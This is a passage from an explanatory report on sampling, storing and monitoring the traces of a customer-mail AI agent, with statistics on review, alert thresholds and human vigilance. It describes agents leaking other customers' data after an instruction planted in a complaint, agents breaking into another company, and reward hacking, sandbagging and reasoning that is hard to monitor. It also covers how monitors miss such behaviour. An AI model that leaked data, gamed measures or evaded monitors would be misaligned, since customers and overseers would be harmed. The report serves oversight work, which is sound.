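Another approach is to keep traces that look unusual. In *Weighted Sampling of Execution Traces* (2018), Las-Casas, Mace and colleagues examined traces from a large ride-sharing company. More than 85% of events had the status code for an ordinary success, while 17 rare codes together accounted for 0.7%, so a random sample would consist mostly of ordinary successes.

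One sampling method counts how often each kind of event occurs in a trace and arranges the traces in a branching tree, with similar ones close together. To pick a trace, the software starts at the top and chooses a branch at random at each fork until it reaches a single trace. A trace $d$ forks from the top has a $2^{-d}$ chance of being picked. Common traces cluster many forks down, while unusual ones tend to be nearer the top, so the software picks each unusual trace more often than each common one.

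This would help find a run in which the agent called a tool it rarely uses. It would do little to find the leaks, because a run that leaks account numbers can have the same events as one that sends a note about a parcel, and differ only in the text of the email.

The company can define its own symptoms from the action records. It could set a trigger for when the agent sends an email after a block in the same run, or when it reads several customers' records before writing to one of them. It could also use a monitor that reads the text. All of these would flag many harmless runs along with the leaks.

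A complaint is a much better sign of failure, but the recipient of the leaked email didn't complain until a day later. The agent works slowly, so a gigabyte of memory on its own machine might hold hours of trace data. However, a trace stays complete only while every machine keeps its part, and a customer database that also serves the company's website may overwrite its part within a minute. To investigate complaints, the company has to store every run for days or weeks, which is feasible if the traces are small enough.

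### Whether agents need sampling at all

The first reason for sampling, delay, hardly applies to agents, because recording an event takes far less time than calling a model. The slowest median that Shah and Kathrotia measured was 81.6 microseconds per record, so 100 records would add about 8 milliseconds to a run.

The second reason is storage. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical agent execution has between tens and a few hundred spans, and gives an example with 64. Suppose each of the company's runs produces 100 events. About ten are the tool calls, and the rest are model calls, policy checks, memory reads and other steps. At the 512 bytes per event that *Agent Flight Recorder* measured, a month of records takes up

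$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 100 \times 512 \text{ bytes} \approx 51 \text{ GB}$$

Six months of these records would fit on an ordinary laptop. Google's clusters produced nearly 600 times as much data in a month, even after Dapper had discarded more than 99.9% of requests. The estimate doesn't depend much on the recorder's design, since Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes.

The company therefore has no good reason to sample its action records, which contain only short fields. But the full contents are far larger, and *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes them as essential for diagnosing an agent's behaviour.

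Traces grow even larger if they store the full input of every model call, because the model usually receives the whole history of the run each time. If a run has ten calls and each adds 10 kilobytes of text, the last call receives 100 kilobytes and all ten together receive 550. At 1,000,000 runs a month, storing every input in full would take 550 gigabytes a month. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash would take 100 gigabytes. The savings grow with the length of the run, and for a run with 100 calls, full inputs would take about fifty times as much space.

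Screenshots take up the most storage. For an agent that works by looking at a screen, Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand steps take up between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes. At that rate, a million runs of 100 steps would need tens or hundreds of terabytes. The company can't retake a screenshot later, because the screen will have changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only the relevant part of each image, or only what changed since the last one.

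Companies find keeping all their telemetry expensive. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes an AI coding agent's telemetry as a "wall of text" that is costly to store and impossible to make sense of. Dubie (2026), in *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*, reports on a survey by Cisco's Splunk in which 57% of organisations spent more on observability than on the infrastructure they were observing. Splunk sells observability software, and the figure covers all telemetry, not just telemetry from agents. Suppliers often charge by volume, so a company can get a large bill for data that would cost very little to keep on a disk. It could keep the complete action records in plain storage and send only a sample to the supplier's dashboard.

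### Keeping every action and sampling the contents

If the full contents are in a separate store, as Shah and Kathrotia also recommend, the company can keep the record of every action and decide separately which texts to keep. For example, it could store everything for the first 30 days and then apply these rules:

| Material | Share kept after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Action records | All |
| Sent emails, blocked drafts and approval prompts | All |
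| Other contents of runs with a block, an alert or a complaint | All |
| Other contents of the remaining runs | 1 in 20, at random |

This works like retroactive sampling, but allows a month instead of a minute to notice a symptom. It also keeps some runs that nobody suspected. If 60 of the 100 leaks show no symptom within the 30 days, the chance of keeping the full contents of at least one is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. If a customer complains in the third month, the auditor can read the email but has only a 5% chance of finding everything the model read before writing it. Privacy may also be a reason to keep less.

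Deleting some contents can be riskier than it seems. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the source texts for a note in the agent's memory for as long as the note exists. Earlier versions matter too. In a study they cite of security flaws in code written by agents, judges agreed least about where a flaw had started when the traces contained only the final file. Draft 1 of the leaked email is part of the explanation even though nobody received it.

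The links between records should also be exempt from sampling. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and checked how often their software could identify the exact step where each fault began. It succeeded 98.3% of the time with complete records, but only 48.3% without the fields that show which texts each step used. The researchers designed both the faults and the records, so the first figure is probably too optimistic for real incidents, but the drop is large enough to suggest that these fields, which take up only a few bytes, are worth keeping.

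*Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing parts of each trace instead of dropping whole traces, because engineers often need ordinary traces to compare with faulty ones. It cites research in which up to 27.17% of searches for a trace failed because the system had discarded it. The paper's program, Autoscope, analyses the source code to find steps that always occur together, then stores only one span from each group, preferring spans that behave abnormally. In tests on two open-source applications, it cut the data by 81.2% and kept 98.1% of the faulty spans.

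This works less well for an agent, because no source code determines which tool the model will call next. Autoscope could probably infer the database query from the call to `read_customer_records`, since the tool always makes that query, but it could not infer whether the agent asked for approval before sending an email. A company could thin traces this way for the conventional software underneath the tools, but should keep every step the model chose.

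Deleting spans at random would be worse than sampling whole traces. *Manage application data volume*, a guide from the vendor Observe, recommends keeping or dropping each trace as a whole because traces with missing spans are hard to debug.

Most work on sampling still aims to remove repetition. *Gleaner* (2026) reports that in a test system for booking train tickets, 24.3% of the paths through the software accounted for 82.3% of the traces. A random sample therefore contains many near-copies and few rare paths. Honeycomb's *Ep. #93, Adaptive Sampling Strategies with Mike Goldsmith* (2026) discusses an adaptive tail sampler that the company has contributed to OpenTelemetry's collector. Such tools can save a lot of money, but a sampler that compares only paths will treat two emails as copies if the agent used the same tools in the same order, even if only one contains another customer's account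 number.

### What reading 500 runs can establish

Storage is cheap, but reviewers don't have time to read every run a company can store. The company should therefore choose which runs people read separately from which runs it stores.

Suppose a reviewer spends a day reading 500 runs, chosen at random, at one minute each. One run in 10,000 contains a leak, so the chance that she sees at least one is

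$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 4.9\%$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one leak, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 runs. That would take 500 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for three people, and they might find only a few of the 100 leaks.

Storing only a sample of traces limits what reviewers can find. If the company had kept only one trace in 1,024, it would have about 977 traces for the month. Even if its reviewers read every one, they would have only a 9.3% chance of seeing a leak.

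Most of the time, then, the reviewer will read 500 runs and find nothing. She can still say something about the leak rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding no leaks in $n$ random runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

When $p$ is small, the solution is very close to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 clean runs the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. If more than 0.6% of runs leaked, a clean sample of this size would turn up less than 5% of the time.

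A manager who hears "we checked 500 runs and found no problems" may think the agent is safe, but that result is compatible with a leak rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 leaks in 1,000,000 runs. This is 60 times as many leaks as the company actually has. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every leak she reads. If she notices half of them and finds no leaks in 500 runs, she can conclude only that the leak rate is below about 1.2%.

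### Reading risky runs more often

Reviewers can find far more leaks in the same time by focusing on runs where a leak is likely. Las-Casas and colleagues mention using their method this way, since engineers can look at only so many traces. An agent's action records give the company better clues to a leak than how unusual a trace looks.

Suppose the agent sent an email after a blocked draft in 2,000 of the month's runs, and these runs contain 40 of the 100 leaks. The reviewer reads 400 of them and spends the rest of her day on 100 random runs from the remaining 998,000:

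| Group | Runs | Leaks | Runs read | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email after a block | 2,000 | 40 | 400 | 1 in 5 | 5 |
| All other runs | 998,000 | 60 | 100 | 1 in 9,980 | 9,980 |

On average she will find eight leaks in the first group, and she is almost certain to find at least one. With 500 purely random runs, her chance of finding any was 4.9%.

But she can no longer take the share of leaks in her sample as the share in all runs. Eight leaks in 500 is 1.6%, which would suggest 16,000 leaks a month. To correct for her choice of runs, she has to count each leak by its weight, which is the inverse of the chance that she would select that run. If run $i$ had a selection probability of $\pi_i$, the estimated total is

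$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{leaks found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Each of the eight leaks had a one-in-five chance of being selected, so each counts as five, and the estimated total is 40. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) uses the same weighting to estimate totals from traces whose spans were sampled at different rates.

The estimate is right for the first group but leaves out the 60 leaks in the second. The 100 random runs have only about a 0.6% chance each month of including one of these, and when they do, the estimate counts that one leak as 9,980. The reviewer would therefore estimate about 40 leaks in nearly every month and about 10,000 roughly once in 14 years. Only the long-run average of these estimates matches the correct figure of 100.

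The random share is still worth reading because it can reveal a common failure that the company's risk rules miss. By the rule of three, 100 clean runs mean that fewer than about 3% of the other runs leak. After a year of clean results, the limit falls to 0.25%, provided the leak rate has stayed about the same. Reviewing a third group, such as emails written after the agent read several customers' records, would probably catch more of the 60 leaks than enlarging the random share.

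Every group should have some chance of being selected. Ertl's method forbids zero rates because a sample can't give an unbiased estimate of something it can never include. If the reviewer read only emails that followed a block, her estimate would stay at 40 however many leaks occurred elsewhere. An insider who learned the sampling rules could also arrange a run that nobody would ever read.

The weighting works only if the company stores each run's selection probability when it makes the selection. It can't reliably reconstruct the figure later, because the rules may change in the middle of the month and one run may qualify under several of them. If one rule selects a run with a chance of 1 in 5 and another independently selects it with a chance of 1 in 10, the combined probability is

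$$1-\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{9}{10} = 28\%$$

When runs are sampled in successive stages, the probabilities multiply. If the company keeps the contents of one run in 20 and a reviewer reads one in ten of those, she reads one run in 200, so each leak she finds counts as 200 in the estimated total.

The sampled flag doesn't contain the sampling rate. Ertl recommends passing on the rate as well, and Dapper stored the sampling probability with each trace. Without this information, even simple totals can be wrong. Observe warns that its product calculates metrics only from the spans it receives, so uneven sampling beforehand distorts those metrics.

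A company that keeps every action record can count its runs, blocked drafts and approvals exactly. It needs sampling weights only for what reviewers learn by reading runs. Runs that a reviewer opens because a customer complained have no selection probability, so the company should exclude them from the random draw and add each leak found in them to the estimate as one leak.

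## Automated screening and alert thresholds

A reviewer who reads 500 runs a day has to leave almost all of the month's 1,000,000 runs to a monitor, a program that scans traces and flags suspicious ones. Some monitors apply fixed rules or measure how unusual a run looks. Others are language models that read the run much as a person would.

### Rules and anomaly scores

A fixed rule is a test that ordinary software can apply to the record. For example, Nian and colleagues describe a rule that an agent may not contact an outside network after reading a certain class of data unless the sensitive parts have been removed first. Such a rule takes very little computing power to run on a million traces, and a reviewer can see exactly why it fired.

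A screening rule catches only what its author anticipated. The outgoing-data rule, for example, missed the spelled-out account numbers in draft 2. A broader pattern would catch more leaks but also stop more harmless emails, much as Aegis misclassified ordinary "or" searches as attacks.

Rules can also screen an agent before its first run. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well monitors found permissions that an agent had but did not need, using 1,187 agent configurations. A scanner with five simple rules found 91% of these permissions. Its published scores imply that about 51% of its flags were correct, compared with 43% for flagging every permission. A language model did slightly better. Even a mediocre check like this might have been useful here, because the customer-mail agent could read several customers' records when writing to one.

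An anomaly detector needs no rules because it learns what runs usually look like and scores each new run by how far it departs from that. Zhao and colleagues measured how often such scores rank a failed run above a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. On coding runs, a standard detector using only simple features such as length and event counts scored 0.765. A detector designed for agents scored 0.767, so the extra design work made almost no difference.

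Those scores are less useful than they look because the failed coding runs were shorter than the successful ones, so a detector could score well mostly by measuring length. Length also explains an earlier result from *GRADE*, where adding information about the links between steps seemed to improve predictions for coding runs. When Zhao and colleagues allowed for a curved relationship between length and failure, the gain fell from 0.147 to about zero.

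On customer-service runs, where length carried little information, the best method reached 0.665, and the graph-based anomaly detectors did no better than chance. The customer-mail agent's work resembles these runs much more than coding runs, so anomaly scoring would probably detect few of its leaks.

### Models that read the run

A language model can recognise an account number written in words. As a monitor, it receives the trace and a question, such as "Did this email give the recipient another customer's data?", and returns a score or a flag, usually with an explanation. To answer that question, it also needs the customer records, because the email alone doesn't show whose account number it contains.

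Having a model read every run probably costs less than employing people to do it. If each run contains 100 kilobytes of text, or very roughly 25,000 tokens, a month's runs come to 25 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading them all once would cost $25,000.

Investigations cost far more per run because investigators keep asking new questions. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation group METR used AI to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on this and was still unsure whether its AI had described the other agents' behaviour correctly.

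OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so their precision, the share of alerts that point to a real failure, was 40%. They also detected 71% to 81% of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, but all of those cases were artificial.

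### Finding the faulty step

A reviewer can check an alert much faster if the monitor also identifies the step where the run went wrong. Two benchmarks published in 2025 measure how well models do this.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When from 127 systems of cooperating agents that had failed to answer questions requiring web searches and other tools. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent responsible and the decisive step. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if there are several, the earliest counts:

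$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{the run failed, but would have succeeded with step } t \text{ corrected}\}$$

In the leaked email case, the answer would be span 05, where the model wrote draft 1. Employee 311 could also have prevented the leak by rejecting draft 2, but this definition excludes her decision because it came later. That answer may be enough for a developer fixing the agent, but it would not satisfy a compliance auditor.

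The labelling took the experts about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. The researchers then tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the one carefully hand-built system in the collection, the best score for naming the step was under 9%.

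Models have since improved a lot, but the strongest models tested still missed the decisive step about half the time. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 identified it in 45.2% of failures, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in between 45.2% and 50.0%. Random guessing would get 11.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 14.2% because the study used only the 126 failures from automatically generated systems and cut each step to 1,500 characters.

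The other benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), is closer to what a company's tracing software produces. It contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces from agents doing research tasks and fixing software. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace, and classified them as reasoning, planning or execution errors. A model has to identify the span where each error occurs and the type of error. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%, and some traces were too long for the models to read.

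Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, got much better results by judging each span separately instead of the whole trace at once. They used the same model, GPT-5.4, both ways:

| | Right span, research | Right span and type, research | Right span, software | Right span and type, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
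| Span by span | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

In the second method, the model scores every span from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the reasoning was sound and whether a tool did its job. If a span fails, every span above it fails too, and so does the run. Separate checks cover the whole run, because some problems don't show in any single span. In one trace, the agent invented figures that it should have taken from a video. The span checks missed that it had searched badly and wasted calls, and the whole-run checks missed a badly formatted tool call.

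Madvil and her co-authors work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, but the difference is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. A bigger concern is that the measure is the share of flagged spans that were right, which doesn't show how many of the errors the method found. Since 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans contain an error, picking real spans at random would score about 29% over the whole benchmark, so GPT-5.4 reading whole traces was hardly better than guessing, and often worse.

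### Good scores for the wrong reasons

If the labelled step is usually the last one, a program that always answers "the last step" will score well without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with always choosing the first, middle or last step, and with choosing at random. A method gets credit only for its lift,

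$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}$$

where $\text{Acc}(f)$ is the method's accuracy and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is that of the best position rule.

Clues other than position can also reveal where an error is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a later benchmark of agent runs with planted errors. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, the benchmark's designers had planted an error by adding an instruction at one step, and the agent wrote no reasoning after that step. Choosing the last step that contained reasoning therefore found 99.7% of the errors, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% by reading the runs.

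Xu and Gao then trained two small models on the benchmark's answers, and both scored at least 99.7%. But when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning after each error, these models lost 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points.

A company that trains a monitor on planted leaks could make the same mistake. For example, if every planted leak involves the same made-up customers, the monitor may just learn their names. It would then do very well in tests but miss most real leaks.

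In another of Xu and Gao's comparisons, GPT-4.1 and a simple program that looked only at the words in the current step each found 50.3% of 163 failures. The simple program found 65.7% of the planted failures but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The planted and natural failures also came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a company should be wary of a detection rate that a supplier measured only on planted failures.

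The choice of measure can hide a useless method too. On a benchmark also named Aegis, the task is to name the agents at fault. Blaming every agent in the conversation scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Ten thousand alerts for 95 leaks

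Suppose the company can choose between two monitors. Monitor A catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. Monitor B catches 70% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean runs. They could easily be the same program with different alert thresholds, because most monitors produce a score and someone has to choose the score at which a run is sent to a person.

With 100 leaks and 999,900 clean runs a month, and five minutes to check each alert, the results are:

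| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks caught | 95 | 70 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Total alerts | 10,094 | 1,070 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Checking time | 841 hours | 89 hours |
| Checking time per leak found | 8.9 hours | 1.3 hours |

Monitor A sounds very accurate, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false. Clean runs outnumber leaks by almost 10,000 to one, so even 1% of them is a hundred times the number of leaks. In general, if a monitor catches a share $r$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean runs, and the base rate is $b$, then

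$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

When failures are this rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Raising $r$ from 70% to 95% improves precision by about a third at best, while cutting $f$ by a factor of ten improves it almost tenfold. For half of monitor B's alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about 0.007% of clean runs, or 70 a month.

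Monitor A catches 25 more leaks than Monitor B but takes 752 more hours, or about 30 hours per extra leak. That could be worthwhile if the company wants to tell every affected customer, but it is harder to justify if the main aim is to find out why leaks happen. Suppose 12 of the leaks come from the instruction in customer C's complaint. Monitor B will almost certainly catch at least one of them, unless they are so alike that it misses them all. The analyst can then use the provenance graph to find every other run that read the complaint.

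The 841-hour estimate also depends on the reviewer giving every alert the same attention. In an eight-hour day she can check 96 of monitor A's alerts, and there is a 40% chance that none of them is a leak. With monitor B, that chance is about 0.2%. Five minutes per alert may also be optimistic. If each alert took as long as the experts needed to label a failure in Who&When, checking monitor A's alerts would take more than 4,600 hours a month.

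#### False alarms add up over a run

A supplier may quote the false-alarm rate per step rather than per run. If a monitor checks every span separately and flags the whole run when any span fails, as the method of Madvil and colleagues does by default, each span is another opportunity for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of $q$ per span and independent errors, the share of clean runs of $n$ spans that it flags is

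$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If an email has 100 spans and each has a 0.1% false-positive rate, the chance of a false alarm is 9.5% per email, or about 95,000 false alarms a month. The method allows the company to require several failed spans before it alerts anyone, but a leak may involve only one bad email. It would be better to use the span scores to show reviewers where to look, and a separate check of the finished email to decide whether to alert them.

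#### Measuring a monitor

The company can easily measure the false-alarm rate. Nearly all its runs are clean, so the share that the monitor flags is a close estimate. Public benchmarks are too small for this. By the rule of three, testers would need about 43,000 clean runs without a false alarm to show that a monitor flags fewer than 0.007% of clean runs. The collections that Zhao and colleagues used contain 1,162 runs, and many of those failed.

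The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the company has to know about leaks that its monitor missed. Suppose it collects 20 known leaks and the monitor catches 19. The detection rate in the test is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. If the 20 leaks came from complaints, they are probably the more obvious ones. Planted leaks may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Random review avoids these biases, but it finds so few leaks that collecting 20 could take years.

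### Screening in stages

The company could also run monitor A on everything and pass its 10,094 alerts to a slower, more thorough model. If the second model kept 90% of the leaks and removed 95% of the false alarms, a person would see about 585 alerts a month, of which 85 or 86 would be real, a precision of 14.6%. Reviewing them would take 49 hours. This setup would find more leaks than monitor B and take less review time.

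This depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If an email looks suspicious to one model because it mentions two customers by name, it may look suspicious to the other for the same reason. If the second model removed only half the false alarms, people would still have to check about 5,100 alerts. The second stage should therefore use information that the first didn't have, such as the customer records or a list of people allowed to share an account.

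OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind for the company's own agents. It has activation probes at the bottom, then a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response. The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026 and found gaps in its coverage.

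An activation probe is a small classifier that works on the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation and suits a first stage that has to screen everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. A company that uses a supplier's model usually can't see these numbers, so it would have to start with rules or a small, cheap model.

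Anthropic is also working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now prioritises research that could help safety work within about 18 months. One aim is to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

A model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to Lindsey. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that relies on a monitor to read a model's reasoning should retest the monitor whenever it switches models, because the detection rate is likely to change.

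This also makes it harder to compare models by counting alerts. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour may well be the main reason, but if the monitor depends partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour it no longer detects. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

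### When to interrupt someone

A monitor's alert can wake an engineer at night or wait in a list until Monday. Google's site reliability engineers explain how they choose between the two, mainly in the books *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) and *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018).

The basic rule is that the system should page someone (interrupt them immediately) only if a person has to act now. If a person has to act but can wait, it should open a ticket in a queue, and if nobody needs to act, it should just keep a log. This rule works well for agents. One suspicious email that has already gone out usually belongs in the queue, because nobody can recall it. Two suspicious emails within an hour that both used customer C's complaint are a good reason to page someone, who can remove the complaint or stop the agent before the complaint leaks again. An email sent without a required approval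 is also a good reason to page someone, provided the record is complete enough to rule out a missing entry.

#### Symptoms that arrive late

Google's engineers prefer alerts on symptoms that users experience, such as a slow website, to alerts on possible causes, such as a nearly full disk, which may do no harm. The symptom of a leaked email is a complaint, but many leaks never produce one. Customer A may not notice the extra account numbers, and customer C may never find out that the company leaked his.

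The company can still get more from symptoms by checking how people reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unexpected failures from users' responses. A reply such as "Whose account is this?" is strong evidence of a leak, and a model can search every reply for similar ones. But these replies arrive after the leak, so the company also needs alerts on causes, such as an email sent after a draft was blocked.

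#### Limits on alerts and unused rules

*Site Reliability Engineering* sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because handling one properly, including finding the cause and writing it up, takes about six hours. Monitor A would raise 168 alerts per shift and monitor B about 18. Most of these take only minutes, so the limit of two doesn't apply directly, but the company can calculate its own limit the same way, by dividing the time reviewers have by the time each alert takes. If it has 100 reviewer hours a month and each alert takes five minutes, it can review 1,200 alerts and should set the threshold to stay within that number.

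The book also recommends considering a rule for removal if it is rarely used, for example less than once a quarter. That makes sense for a service where important failures are frequent. But for an agent, a rule that fires when an email contains an entire customer table can go two years without firing and still be worth keeping.

Judging a rule by what happened after it fired is safer. If reviewers have checked 400 alerts from one rule and none was a real problem, its precision is probably below 0.75%, by the rule of three. The company should narrow or delete that rule unless the failure it is meant to detect is serious enough to justify the review time.

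#### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. If the company's target is that 99.99% of runs don't leak, the budget for 1,000,000 runs is 100 leaks. The burn rate measures how fast the service is using it up:

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{\text{observed failure rate}}{\text{failure rate that the target allows}}$$

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly until the end of the period. *The Site Reliability Workbook* suggests the following starting points for a 30-day budget, shown here with the number of leaks they would mean for the company:

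| Budget used | Within | Burn rate | Response | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page | 2 |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page | 5 |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Ticket | 10 |

This works very well for a website with thousands of failures an hour, because it ignores brief trouble and reacts quickly to serious trouble. But 100 leaks a month are too few for it. Even if the leak rate never changed, two or more leaks would fall in the same hour about six times a month by chance, and someone would get a page each time. For services with little traffic, the workbook's suggestions include combining several services and generating artificial requests. The company could similarly send test cases with invented customers through the agent every day, which would at least show whether the monitor was still working.

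A more basic difficulty is that the company can't count leaks as they happen, only alerts, and most alerts are false. If the number of leaks tripled to 300 a month, monitor A's alerts would rise from 10,094 to about 10,280, an increase of less than 2% that random variation alone could easily produce. Monitor B's alerts would rise from 1,070 to about 1,210, which is well outside the usual variation. So although monitor B misses more leaks, it would be much better at showing that leaks had increased.

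A budget for leaks may not make sense at all. A website that was down for ten minutes can make up for it by staying up for the rest of the month, but a week without leaks doesn't help the customer whose account number went to a stranger.

Error budgets suit failures that are frequent and easy to count, such as failed tool calls, approvals that time out and actions with missing fields. The agent sends an email after a blocked draft about 67 times a day, so the company would notice within a day if that number doubled. A sudden rise might mean that someone had planted an instruction, the supplier had changed the model, or a new version of the outgoing-data rule was blocking too much. Reading a few of the runs would usually show which.

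## Evidence on human monitors in hospitals, baggage screening and security teams

A monitor that flags 70 of the month's 100 leaks helps only if the person checking its alerts recognises the leaks. Radiologists, airport screeners, nurses and security analysts do similar work, and researchers have measured how often they miss what they are looking for.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar observers on patrol flights missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported the rare jumps of two steps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

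A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance among Mackworth's volunteers, but urging them to pay attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

A reviewer who reports fewer leaks late in the day may have become worse at telling leaks from harmless emails, or she may just want more evidence before she reports one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If $H$ is the share of real targets she reports (hits) and $F$ is the share of harmless cases she wrongly reports (false alarms), then

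$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Her sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well she can tell the two kinds of case apart. Her criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence she wants, and a higher value means she is stricter.

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of the leaks and 5% of the harmless runs she reads in the morning. Her $d'$, a measure of how well she distinguishes leaks from harmless runs, is then about 2.5. By the afternoon she needs stronger evidence before she flags a run, and she flags only 1% of the harmless ones. If her $d'$ hasn't changed, she now catches only 56% of the leaks.

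Psychologists have disagreed about the cause of the decrement since 1963, when one team attributed it to a stricter criterion and another to lost sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell. But people in these tests often raise almost no false alarms. If they become stricter, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that may not be real. Someone who stops looking for a few minutes can produce a similar result. Klein and Feltmate accept both criticisms but think it would be wrong to dismiss lost sensitivity altogether.

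The answer affects what a company should do. Rest might restore a reviewer's sensitivity, but if she has become too strict about what she flags, telling her to flag doubtful cases may help more.

#### Whether it happens at work

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance over time on a monitoring task, but only four from real workplaces. One study of radar operators found a decline but gave few details of its methods. Another found none, and neither did a study of baggage screeners. In Norwegian breast screening, detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%.

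Their own study covered 1,069,566 women in England and the 360 experts who read their mammograms. Cancer detection did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most experts more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55.

The order of the cases doesn't explain this, because the two experts who read each set of mammograms went through them in opposite orders for about half the women, and both still sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on. The researchers suggest that the experts became stricter about whom to recall, but no less able to see cancers. In Norway, a similar change may have led readers to miss a few cancers because they started from a different threshold.

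Airports have rules based on the older view. European screeners may look at X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that this limit did not come from research on X-ray screening. The American limit is 30 minutes, and Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish its origin.

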